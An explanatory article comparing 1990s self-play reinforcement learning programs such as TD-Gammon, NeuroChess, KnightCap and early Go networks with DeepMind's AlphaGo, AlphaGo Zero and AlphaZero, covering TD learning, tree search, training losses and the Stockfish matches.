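# What AlphaGo and AlphaZero revealed about the limits of 1990s self-play learning

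## What did self-play learning achieve in the 1990s, and where did it fail?

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games it plays against itself or its earlier versions. The programmer supplies the rules and a procedure for learning from results. Arthur Samuel of IBM used a similar method to build a checkers program in the 1950s. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used self-play to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that came close to the best human players at backgammon. Other researchers soon tried similar methods on chess and on Go, an East Asian game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones, but their programs stayed far below the level of the best human players.

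Two decades later, self-play succeeded in both Go and chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, experts had expected to wait at least ten more years for play at grandmaster level. AlphaGo Zero then trained without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero started from random play and went on to play 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, without losing any. The newer programs had much larger networks, a different kind of lookahead and far more computing power than those of the 1990s. Their success makes it possible to ask which of these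 differences had held the older programs back, and whether the old methods were fundamentally wrong or only run at too small a scale.

### How a program learns from its own games

A program that plays a board game has to tell good positions from bad ones. It can do this with a *value function*, which takes a position and estimates the expected result, for instance as a number between 0 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move. A program can get a policy from a value function with little computation, by trying every legal move and playing the one that leads to the position with the highest value. TD-Gammon chose its moves this way instead of learning a separate policy, and so did the Go programs of the 1990s, with some added randomness during training.

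The input to a value function can be the raw board, such as the number of checkers on each point in backgammon. It can also include *handcrafted features*, quantities that people have designed to describe what matters in a position: the strength of a blockade in backgammon, say, or the safety of the king in chess. Most chess programs multiplied each feature $\phi_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and added up the products:

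$$V(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(x)$$

Such a linear function is quick to compute, but it gives each feature the same weight whatever the rest of the board looks like. A neural network avoids this restriction by adding a layer of *hidden units* between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it into a fixed range, and together the units can represent values that depend on context. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the example of the 7 point in backgammon. Holding it helps early in the game, when it blocks the opponent and serves as a landing spot, but hurts late in the game, when all the player's other checkers have come home.

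Chess programs combine evaluation with lookahead. In a *minimax* search, the program builds a tree of its own moves and the opponent's replies, alternating to some depth. It evaluates the positions at the tips and passes the values back up the tree, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. *Alpha-beta search* reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the first candidate move guarantees an advantage of one pawn, and the program then finds a reply to the second candidate that leaves it two pawns down. The second move is certainly worse than the first, so the program can skip all the other replies to it.

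Even with this saving, the work grows exponentially with depth, at a rate set by the number of possible moves. Chess offers 30 to 40 moves in a typical position. Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every *ply* (a move by one side) has several hundred continuations, too many for the deep search that was practical in chess.

Chess players and programmers usually state playing strength on the *Elo* scale. A player with a rating lead of $d$ points has an expected score of

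$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 75% and a lead of 500 about 95%.

As for the learning, the difficulty is that a backgammon game lasts 50 or 60 moves and yields a single result, which does not show which moves deserved the credit. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which Richard Sutton put into its modern form in the 1980s, gets round this by comparing successive predictions. If a value function were perfect, its estimate would on average stay the same from one position to the next, because each estimate would already include whatever was likely to follow. A systematic change is a sign of error, and the program corrects it by moving the earlier estimate towards the later one:

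$$\delta_t = V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t), \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the position at time $t$, $w$ are the weights of the value function, $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and $\nabla_w V(x_t)$ gives how strongly each weight affects the value of $x_t$. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $V(x_{t+1})$. In a game where only the final result counts, information about winning and losing enters only at this step, and over many games it spreads back to the values of earlier positions.

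If the program rates a position at 0.50 and, after the next move, rates the new position at 0.60, $\delta_t$ is 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a table that has one entry per position, the 0.50 entry rises to 0.51. The fuller version of the method, TD($\lambda$), also passes a shrinking share of the correction back to earlier positions. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the entry one step further back rises by 0.007 and the one before that by 0.0049. With $\lambda = 0$, only the 0.50 entry changes.

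Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. A network instead computes values from weights that all positions share, so correcting the value of one position also shifts the values of similar ones. This lets the program judge positions it has never met, but it loses the mathematical guarantees. *KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver) explains that TD($\lambda$) provably converges to near-optimal weights for linear value functions if the choice of moves does not depend on the weights. A neural network in self-play breaks both conditions. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski say openly in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), a longer account of their Go work, that they and many others use the rule where no proof covers it. Researchers had to find out by trying whether it would work in a given game.

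### Backgammon: the success

Tesauro's network had one layer of 40 to 80 hidden units and four outputs, for a plain win and a double-value win (a "gammon") by either side. During training it played both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score. Its weights were random at first, so it played terribly, and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. Within the first few thousand games it learned to hit exposed checkers, play safe and build new points, and it learned subtler ideas after some tens of thousands.

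In the first TD-Gammon experiments, the network received only the raw board as input. The best of these networks had 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games, and reached what Tesauro calls a strong intermediate level. It was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games and that had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handcrafted features to the input, and all the numbered versions of TD-Gammon have them. The results that made the program famous therefore came from a network that learned by self-play but had human backgammon concepts in its input.

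Kaelbling, Littman and Moore judge the raw-board version more harshly in *Reinforcement Learning*, their 1996 survey of the field. They rate its results against top professionals as "Poor" in a table, though they acknowledge in the text that it played respectably. The two verdicts are compatible, since an intermediate player does poorly against professionals.

For the later versions, the survey's figures on training and Tesauro's on lookahead and match play combine as follows:

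| Version | Training games | Hidden units | Lookahead | Result against top players | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 80 | 1 ply | Lost by 13 points in 51 games | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 40 | 2 plies | Lost by 7 points in 38 games | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 80 | 2 plies | Lost by 1 point in 40 games | 0.03 |

A few dozen games is a small sample in a game of dice, and the last row comes from one session against one opponent, the former world champion Bill Robertie. Training also doesn't account for all of the improvement, because version 2.0 added deeper lookahead. The judgement of experts who went through the program's moves is perhaps better evidence. Robertie put version 1.0 at 0.2 to 0.25 points per game behind world-class players. Most commercial programs at the time were more than a point behind, and the best of them was 0.66 behind. He judged version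 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point of the best players alive.

The program also changed how people play. For thirty years nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a move called slotting, which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers higher. Robertie published an analysis that supported the split, based on playing each position to the end many times with different dice rolls. (In 1996 Tesauro tried using such playouts to choose moves.) A few top players experimented with the split and won tournaments, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from serious competition.

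Kit Woolsey, another of the world's leading backgammon players, thought TD-Gammon's judgement was far better than any human's in vague positional struggles, but that its technique was imperfect where a person could calculate the answer. Woolsey thought chess computers were the exact reverse, superb at calculation and weak where it was unclear what was going on. TD learning later ran into much the same trouble with calculation that Woolsey had seen in TD-Gammon.

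### Chess: too slow to search, too blunt to do without

Several people had tried TD learning on chess by the mid-1990s, some with systems very like TD-Gammon, but none had reached the level of GNU-Chess, a free program that served as the common benchmark. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (Thrun, 1995) described a more elaborate attempt, NeuroChess. Its value network had up to 80 hidden units and took as input 175 handcrafted features from the computer chess veteran Hans Berliner. TD learning adjusted the value of each position towards the value two plies later, multiplied by 0.98. Thrun found that learning failed completely without this small discount.

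NeuroChess had human help beyond its features. Each training game opened with moves from a database of grandmaster games, and the program finished it by playing itself. Thrun had also trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the features of a position two plies ahead. The program used this network to identify which features of the current position mattered for what came next, so it needed fewer examples to learn, say, the danger of a knight attacking king and queen at once.

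With both programs searching two plies, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, or 13%. It won 11 games when GNU-Chess searched four plies. The 13% may slightly understate how strong NeuroChess became. Thrun gives the number of wins at several stages of training, and these appear to be running totals. If so, NeuroChess won 101 of its last 400 games at equal depth, about 25%. It was still improving when the experiment stopped. But comparing the programs at equal depth favours NeuroChess, because its network took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as an optimised linear function did. With equal thinking time, GNU-Chess would have searched much deeper.

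NeuroChess tended to move its queen to the middle of the board within the first few moves, which is a beginner's mistake. Grandmasters put a queen there only when it is safe, so central queens were correlated with winning in the database. The network learned that correlation but not that the queen had to be safe. Thrun reports that more self-play removed the fault, but self-play required search and made training drastically slower.

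Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, at the Australian National University, approached the problem from the other side in the late 1990s. Their program KnightCap kept the fast linear evaluation and deep alpha-beta search of ordinary chess programs, and they adapted TD learning to fit. In a minimax search, the value of the current position is really the value of one position at the tip of the tree, the one that best play by both sides would reach. Their method, TDLeaf($\lambda$), compares these tip positions from one move to the next and corrects the weights there. (Silver and colleagues, looking back in 2017, call KnightCap's evaluation function a neural network; its authors describe it as linear.)

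KnightCap began with hand-set piece values (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and every other weight at zero. It then played fast games against people and programs on a free internet chess server. In three days and 308 games, its rating climbed from 1650 to 2150, a rating that Baxter and colleagues equate with a human master. On the Elo scale, that gain means an expected score of 95% against its former self. Two repeat runs ended at about the same level.

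KnightCap's control experiments are more revealing than the headline result. When every weight started at the value of one pawn, so that a queen counted no more than a knight, the program's rating started around 1250 and reached only 1550 after more than a thousand games. When KnightCap started with the proper piece values but trained for 600 games against itself, it scored 11% in a 100-game match against the version trained online, which had played half as many training games. That score corresponds to a deficit of roughly 360 Elo points.

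The 11% does not show that self-play fails in general, because KnightCap is deterministic and played much the same game against itself again and again. At about the same time, Donald Beal and Martin Smith ran nearly the same algorithm in self-play with some random moves mixed in, and it learned sensible piece values within 2,000 games. Piece values were all it had to learn, so this shows only that self-play could supply some of what KnightCap's makers had put in by hand.

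Baxter and colleagues write that programs that searched faster and deeper routinely crushed KnightCap. They doubted that a better evaluation function could fix this, because it would have to predict tactics without calculating them.

### Go: learning in place of search

A learned value function was more attractive in Go because nothing else worked well. A Go position has around 200 moves on average, too many for the kind of search that worked in chess, yet even beginners sometimes read 60 plies ahead along a single line. Conventional Go programs consisted of hand-written rules and patterns, and played barely better than a human beginner.

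Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), began by copying TD-Gammon as directly as they could. They used the 9×9 beginners' board instead of the full 19×19 board. Their network had 82 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output. Because Go has no dice, they made the network choose its moves at random, favoring moves it rated higher, and reduced the randomness as training went on. After 659,000 games of self-play, it could barely beat Wally, a weak public-domain program.

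They then gave the network a structure that suited the game: it shared weights across the board and predicted the fate of each point separately. A network of this design with fewer than 500 weights narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, whereas the plain network had needed 659,000.

Training against other programs worked even better, up to a point. A network that practised against a version of Wally with random moves mixed in soon overtook the self-play network, but after about 2,000 games it was adapting to Wally's peculiarities and getting worse against other opponents. The researchers switched its opponent to *The Many Faces of Go*, a commercial program, and after 1,000 more games the network could beat it reliably. They had set *Many Faces* to level 2 or 3 out of 20, which in effect turned off its deep lookahead. Schraudolph and colleagues consider this a fair contest of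 judgement, since their own program looked only one ply ahead, but it is a very weak test of playing strength. They never trained fully on the 19×19 board because they lacked the computing power.

Enzenberger (1996), in *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network*, went further by building knowledge of Go into the program. His program, NeuroGo, treated each connected string of stones as a unit, and its inputs included how many free neighbouring points a string had and whether the opponent could capture it by a particular forcing sequence. The relations between strings determined which parts of the network were connected, and a separate algorithm recognised some groups of stones that could not be captured. NeuroGo trained entirely by self-play, again with random variation in the choice of moves. After about 4,500 games on the 9×9 board, the largest version played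 as well as *Many Faces* set to level 8. Judging by how conventional Go programs compared with people, that is the standard of a weak amateur.

| Program | Value function and input | Training | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Neural network; raw board and handcrafted features | 1.5 million games of self-play | Near parity with the best human players |
| NeuroChess | Neural network; 175 handcrafted features | 2,400 games, with grandmaster openings and then self-play | Won 13% against GNU-Chess, both searching 2 plies |
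| KnightCap | Linear; handcrafted features, piece values set by hand | 308 games against people and programs | Rating of 2150, up from 1650 |
| Plain Go network | Neural network; raw 9×9 board | 659,000 games of self-play | Narrowly better than Wally |
| Structured Go network | Neural network with under 500 weights; raw 9×9 board | 3,000 games against two programs | Beat *Many Faces* at level 2–3 of 20 |
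| NeuroGo | Neural network; handcrafted features, 9×9 board | About 4,500 games of self-play | Level with *Many Faces* at level 8 of 20 |

The programs in the table trained on very different numbers of games. TD-Gammon 2.1 had over 600 times as many as NeuroChess and over 300 times as many as NeuroGo. Of the chess and Go programs, only the plain Go network trained on a scale close to TD-Gammon's, and it lacked the handcrafted features that had raised TD-Gammon above intermediate level. So the record contains no test of a well-designed chess or Go network trained on a million or more games. The results show that TD-Gammon's approach failed to transfer to chess and Go at the scale of training feasible at the time, but they don't show that it could not work.

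### What people thought had gone wrong

In a 1996 survey of the field, Kaelbling and colleagues wrote that nothing close to TD-Gammon's success had followed in other games, such as Go and chess, and that it remained open "if and how the success of TD-Gammon can be repeated in other domains". Othello perhaps came nearest. Tesauro mentions a self-taught Othello network by Jean-François Isabelle that convincingly beat a conventional program of "intermediate-advanced" strength.

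The most common explanation was that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play, chiefly because of the dice. They push a program into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores even if it wasn't designed to. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program might settle into a narrow range of positions and a terrible strategy that happens to hold up against itself. The dice also help bring every game to an end, even between random players, so there is always a result to learn from. Both Go projects used artificial randomness, and their play remained weak. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that forced exploration alone was enough, though neither project establishes how much randomness is needed or what kind.

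Another possible explanation for self-play's success in backgammon is the game's smoothness. Because dice rolls are still to come, a small change in a backgammon position makes a small change in the chance of winning. A chess position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and moving one pawn by one square can change the result. Networks fit smooth functions far more easily than jagged ones, so Thrun thought the raw board was a poor choice of input for chess. Tesauro added that even a linear function of the raw backgammon board, which can capture rules like "exposed checkers are bad", plays better than a typical human beginner and so gives learning a useful starting point. He expected a linear function to play worse than a beginner in chess and Go, where the value of a piece or stone depends so much on its neighbours. If they were right, a network trained on the raw board should fail at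 chess however long it trains, or at least would need to be of a very different kind.

Baxter and colleagues emphasized the role of lookahead. Looking one or two plies ahead is enough to compete with people at backgammon, possibly because the dice keep people from looking much further. Chess and Othello are full of tactics that no one can judge without calculating several moves deep. But deep minimax search has to evaluate enormous numbers of positions, so each evaluation must be fast, which ruled out neural networks. Designers had to choose between a network and deep search; NeuroChess used a network, and KnightCap used deep search. Plaat, who worked on game programs in the 1990s, recalls that until 2013 researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many stubborn students' master's theses had confirmed it. But the argument against networks assumed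 that lookahead had to be something like minimax, and that assumption was open to challenge.

A shortage of computing got less attention, but Thrun listed it first of NeuroChess's two fundamental problems. Training time was limited, and he expected excellent chess only after a very large amount of training. The second problem was that the features left out part of the board and the network could not distinguish all their combinations. Thrun also doubted that a TD-like method would ever learn to play good openings. More machines would fix the first problem, but the second might require a different network or method.

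Kaelbling and colleagues concluded from work on robots and factory controllers, as well as games, that "we must give up *tabula rasa* learning techniques" to solve highly complex problems. They argued that learners need built-in human knowledge to guide them, rather than starting from a blank slate.

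## How do AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn to play?

DeepMind's three systems relied on progressively less human knowledge. AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, which its successors did not use. All three combine neural networks with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a kind of lookahead that simulates many lines of play, returns more often to promising moves and averages the results.

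Researchers introduced MCTS in 2006, and by 2015 the strongest Go programs all used it. Those programs judged a position mainly by averaging the results of many *rollouts*, in which both sides play quick, partly random moves until the game ends. This took them to a strong amateur level, where Plaat recalls they had been stuck for years. AlphaGo added deep neural networks to pick out the moves worth examining and to judge the positions they led to.

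### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to imitate human players. The network had 13 layers and was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. It was trained on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, each paired with the move the human player chose. For each position, training adjusted the weights to give that move a higher probability.

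On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Its input included handcrafted features, but these contributed little, since accuracy was still 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves as input. The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the large network needed 3 milliseconds.

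A network that predicts human moves also predicts human mistakes. To make it better at winning, the team let a copy of it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and improved it with a *policy-gradient* method. Such a method adjusts the policy directly from the results of games, without estimating the value of any position along the way. For each move in a finished game, the weights change as follows:

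$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the network's weights, and $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the move $a_t$ that it played in position $s_t$. The result $z_t$ is $+1$ if the player who made the move won and $-1$ if they lost. The derivative is the direction in which the weights must change to make the move more likely. So the rule makes all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely.

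This is crude for a single game, because the winner's blunders get the same reward as its best moves. But over many games, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, and the errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network used no lookahead. The best earlier network trained purely by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

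The team trained the value network last. When they trained it to predict the winners of the human games, it memorised the results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result. To prevent this, the team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The errors were then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

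In the finished program, the tree search took its move suggestions from the policy network trained to imitate human players. The search worked better with that network than with the one improved by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the network on a single best one. Self-play did help the value network, which judges positions, because it learned more from the stronger policy network's games than from the weaker one's.

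### How the tree search works

The search is easiest to follow in the version that AlphaGo Zero introduced and AlphaZero kept with small changes. It uses one network, which takes a position $s$ and outputs a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the possible moves and an estimate $v$ of the result for the player to move. The estimate ranges from $-1$ for a certain loss to $+1$ for a certain win.

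The program builds a tree that starts from the current position. For every move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores the probability $P(s,a)$ that the network gave to the move, the number of visits $N(s,a)$ and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions the search has reached through it. One simulation has three steps:

1. *Select.* From the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. In each position it takes the move with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
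2. *Expand and evaluate.* The network evaluates the new position once. The program adds the legal moves to the tree with their probabilities from $\mathbf{p}$, and sets their visit counts and average values to zero. If the game is over, the rules supply the result instead.
3. *Back up.* The program returns along the line it followed. It adds one visit to every move on the line and includes the new value in that move's average. It reverses the sign for the opponent's moves, since what is good for one side is bad for the other.

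The term $U$ is a bonus for exploration:

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum is the total number of visits to all legal moves $b$ in the position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of exploration. It starts at 1.25 in DeepMind's pseudocode for AlphaZero, which the forum thread *Alphazero news* reproduces. The bonus is large for a move with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q$.

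Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has visited them 100 times in total. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.25$, the numbers might be:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q + U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The next simulation tries C, even though C has the worst average, because two visits are too few to dismiss it. If the new position has a value of −0.70 for the player who moved, C's average falls to −0.30 and its sum to about 0.01, so the search goes back to A. If the value is +0.80 instead, C's average rises to 0.20 and the next simulation tries C again.

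When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the starting position into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how random the choice of move is. At $\tau = 1$ the program chooses each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are a safer guide than the averages, because one bad estimate can give a move with only two visits a high average. In the example, after the unsuccessful visit to C, the search would give A, B and C probabilities of 78%, 19% and 3%, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% from the network alone.

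The original AlphaGo instead took its move probabilities from the policy network trained by imitation, and evaluated a new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout. Versions that used only the value network or only rollouts lost at least 95% of their games against the version that used both. Even without rollouts, AlphaGo was stronger than any other Go program, an early sign that a learned value function could replace rollouts.

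On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played using its tree search. The team repeated this cycle of play and training several times, so the search had begun to produce the program's own training data.

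### AlphaGo Zero: training the network on its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained only through this cycle. It used no human games, handcrafted features or rollouts. A single *residual network* replaced the separate policy and value networks. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The network's input was the colour to play and the stones on the board in the current position and the seven before it. It needed some history because the rules of Go forbid repeating a position.

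Training starts with random weights. The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations for every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For each position $s$ it stores the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and at the end of the game it adds the result $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move in that position won and $-1$ if that player lost. The network then learns from these records by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets:

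$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ is the squared difference between the result $z$ and the network's estimate $v$. If the network had estimated 0.20 for a position and the player won, the term would be $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ means $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, summed over all moves, and is smallest when the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ equal the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In the example with three moves it is 0.69, and training could reduce it to its minimum of 0.61 by changing the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 19% and 3%. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights $\theta$, and $c$ is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network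 less likely to memorise its training data.

The loop is a form of *policy iteration*, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving it. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to choose those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The network also learns more from each game than AlphaGo's policy gradient allowed, because the policy gradient applied a single win or loss to every move in the game. AlphaGo Zero gets a target for each position that covers every legal move, including those it did not play.

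Like the Go programs of the 1990s, AlphaGo Zero needed an artificial source of randomness, because Go has no dice. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves with probability proportional to their visit counts in the search. At the start of each search, it also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that any move could be tried, though the search could still reject bad ones.

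AlphaGo Zero's developers guarded against the network getting worse during training. Only the best version so far generated games, 25,000 at a time, and the network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new version replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect.

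After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner and greedily captured stones. After 19 hours it had a grasp of territory and which groups of stones could survive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and came to prefer some new variants. It learned to read ladders late, although they are among the first things people learn in Go. Ladders are long forced captures that can run across the whole board.

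The team stopped this first run after three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero then won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, under the same time limits as that match. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. After it, AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. The match shows that a program could play at the highest level without this human help, but not that the help did harm, because the two programs' training also differed in other ways.

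A better controlled comparison used the self-taught network from the three-day run. The team trained an identical network to predict moves in human games and gave it the same search. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network chose the human move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from random play. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures are from the paper's table, though one sentence in the paper states the reverse.) Self-play had therefore taught the network to judge positions that it would often not have reached through its own moves.

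### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a few properties specific to Go. A Go position has the same value after a rotation or a reflection, so the program could turn each training position into eight. Go also has no draws under the rules it used. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed these assumptions in AlphaZero, which they described in a preprint in December 2017 and a fuller paper in *Science* a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero does not use symmetries, and its $z$ can also be 0, for a draw. It also drops the qualifying matches between versions and instead trains a single network continuously, using the latest weights to generate the next games.

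The search, the loss, the network design and nearly all the settings are the same in all three games. One exception is the exploration noise, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Each game also needs its own encoding of positions and moves. In chess, Silver and colleagues represent a move as the square of the piece that moves and one of 73 ways of moving it: 56 combinations of direction and distance, 8 knight moves and 9 ways for a pawn to promote to a piece other than a queen. This gives $8 \times 8 \times 73 = 4{,}672$ possible outputs, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. Using a plain list of moves instead slowed training slightly but gave almost the same playing strength, so the result did not depend on a clever encoding.

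The team trained a separate network for each game. In the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and 24 million of shogi, with 800 simulations per move. This took 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi on thousands of specialised chips, so the short times are a poor measure of the computing used.

In the *Science* matches, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run, which had trained for the same number of steps as AlphaZero. The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat Master was much stronger and did not play in this match.

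| System | Human games | Handcrafted features | Rollouts | Symmetries of Go | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 match version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start training | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | No | Yes | 100–0 against the 2016 match version; 89–11 against Master |
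| AlphaZero | No | No | No | No | Beat Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi and the three-day AlphaGo Zero at Go |

### The two matches against Stockfish

The chess result in the preprint received the most attention and criticism. Of the 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 parallel threads and had a one-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions the program has already examined so that it doesn't have to search them again.

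Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought these conditions made the score almost meaningless. Doggers included his objections in a collection of early reactions in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's programmers had put much work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The hash table was far too small for 64 threads, hardly anyone had tested Stockfish with so many, and the version was a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book (a stored set of good first moves) and that AlphaZero ran on much more powerful hardware.

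For the *Science* paper, AlphaZero played Stockfish in a new match of 1,000 games. Each player had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds for each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that it also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and tablebases, which give perfect play in endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

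Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57.5% in the second, a lead of about 52. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* calls the two results roughly the same and puts the second at +104 Elo, but a 57.5% score is too low for that figure. The better conditions for Stockfish, or the longer thinking time for both sides, seem to have halved AlphaZero's lead. AlphaZero still won the second match, with about 25 wins for each loss.

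In further matches that tested the remaining objections, AlphaZero won by a similar margin against a newer version of Stockfish from January 2018. It also beat a Stockfish with a strong opening book, though it lost a substantial number of games with Black. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Pete reports that Stockfish pulled ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

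The difference in hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero used four of Google's neural-network chips as well as 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not use such chips. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so neither the number of chips nor the number of positions gives a fair common measure. The dispute over which program was stronger matters little for comparison with the 1990s, because both were superhuman and far stronger than NeuroChess and KnightCap.

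### What the new systems share with TD-Gammon

Like TD-Gammon, AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games, learns a value function with a neural network, and gets its information about winning and losing from the results of those games. Even the learning rules for the value function are close relatives. TD learning corrects an estimate by $\delta_t$, the change from one position to the next. If $\lambda = 1$ in TD($\lambda$), later changes reach back at full strength, and the corrections to $V(x_t)$ over the rest of the game add up to

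$$\delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{T-1} = z - V(x_t)$$

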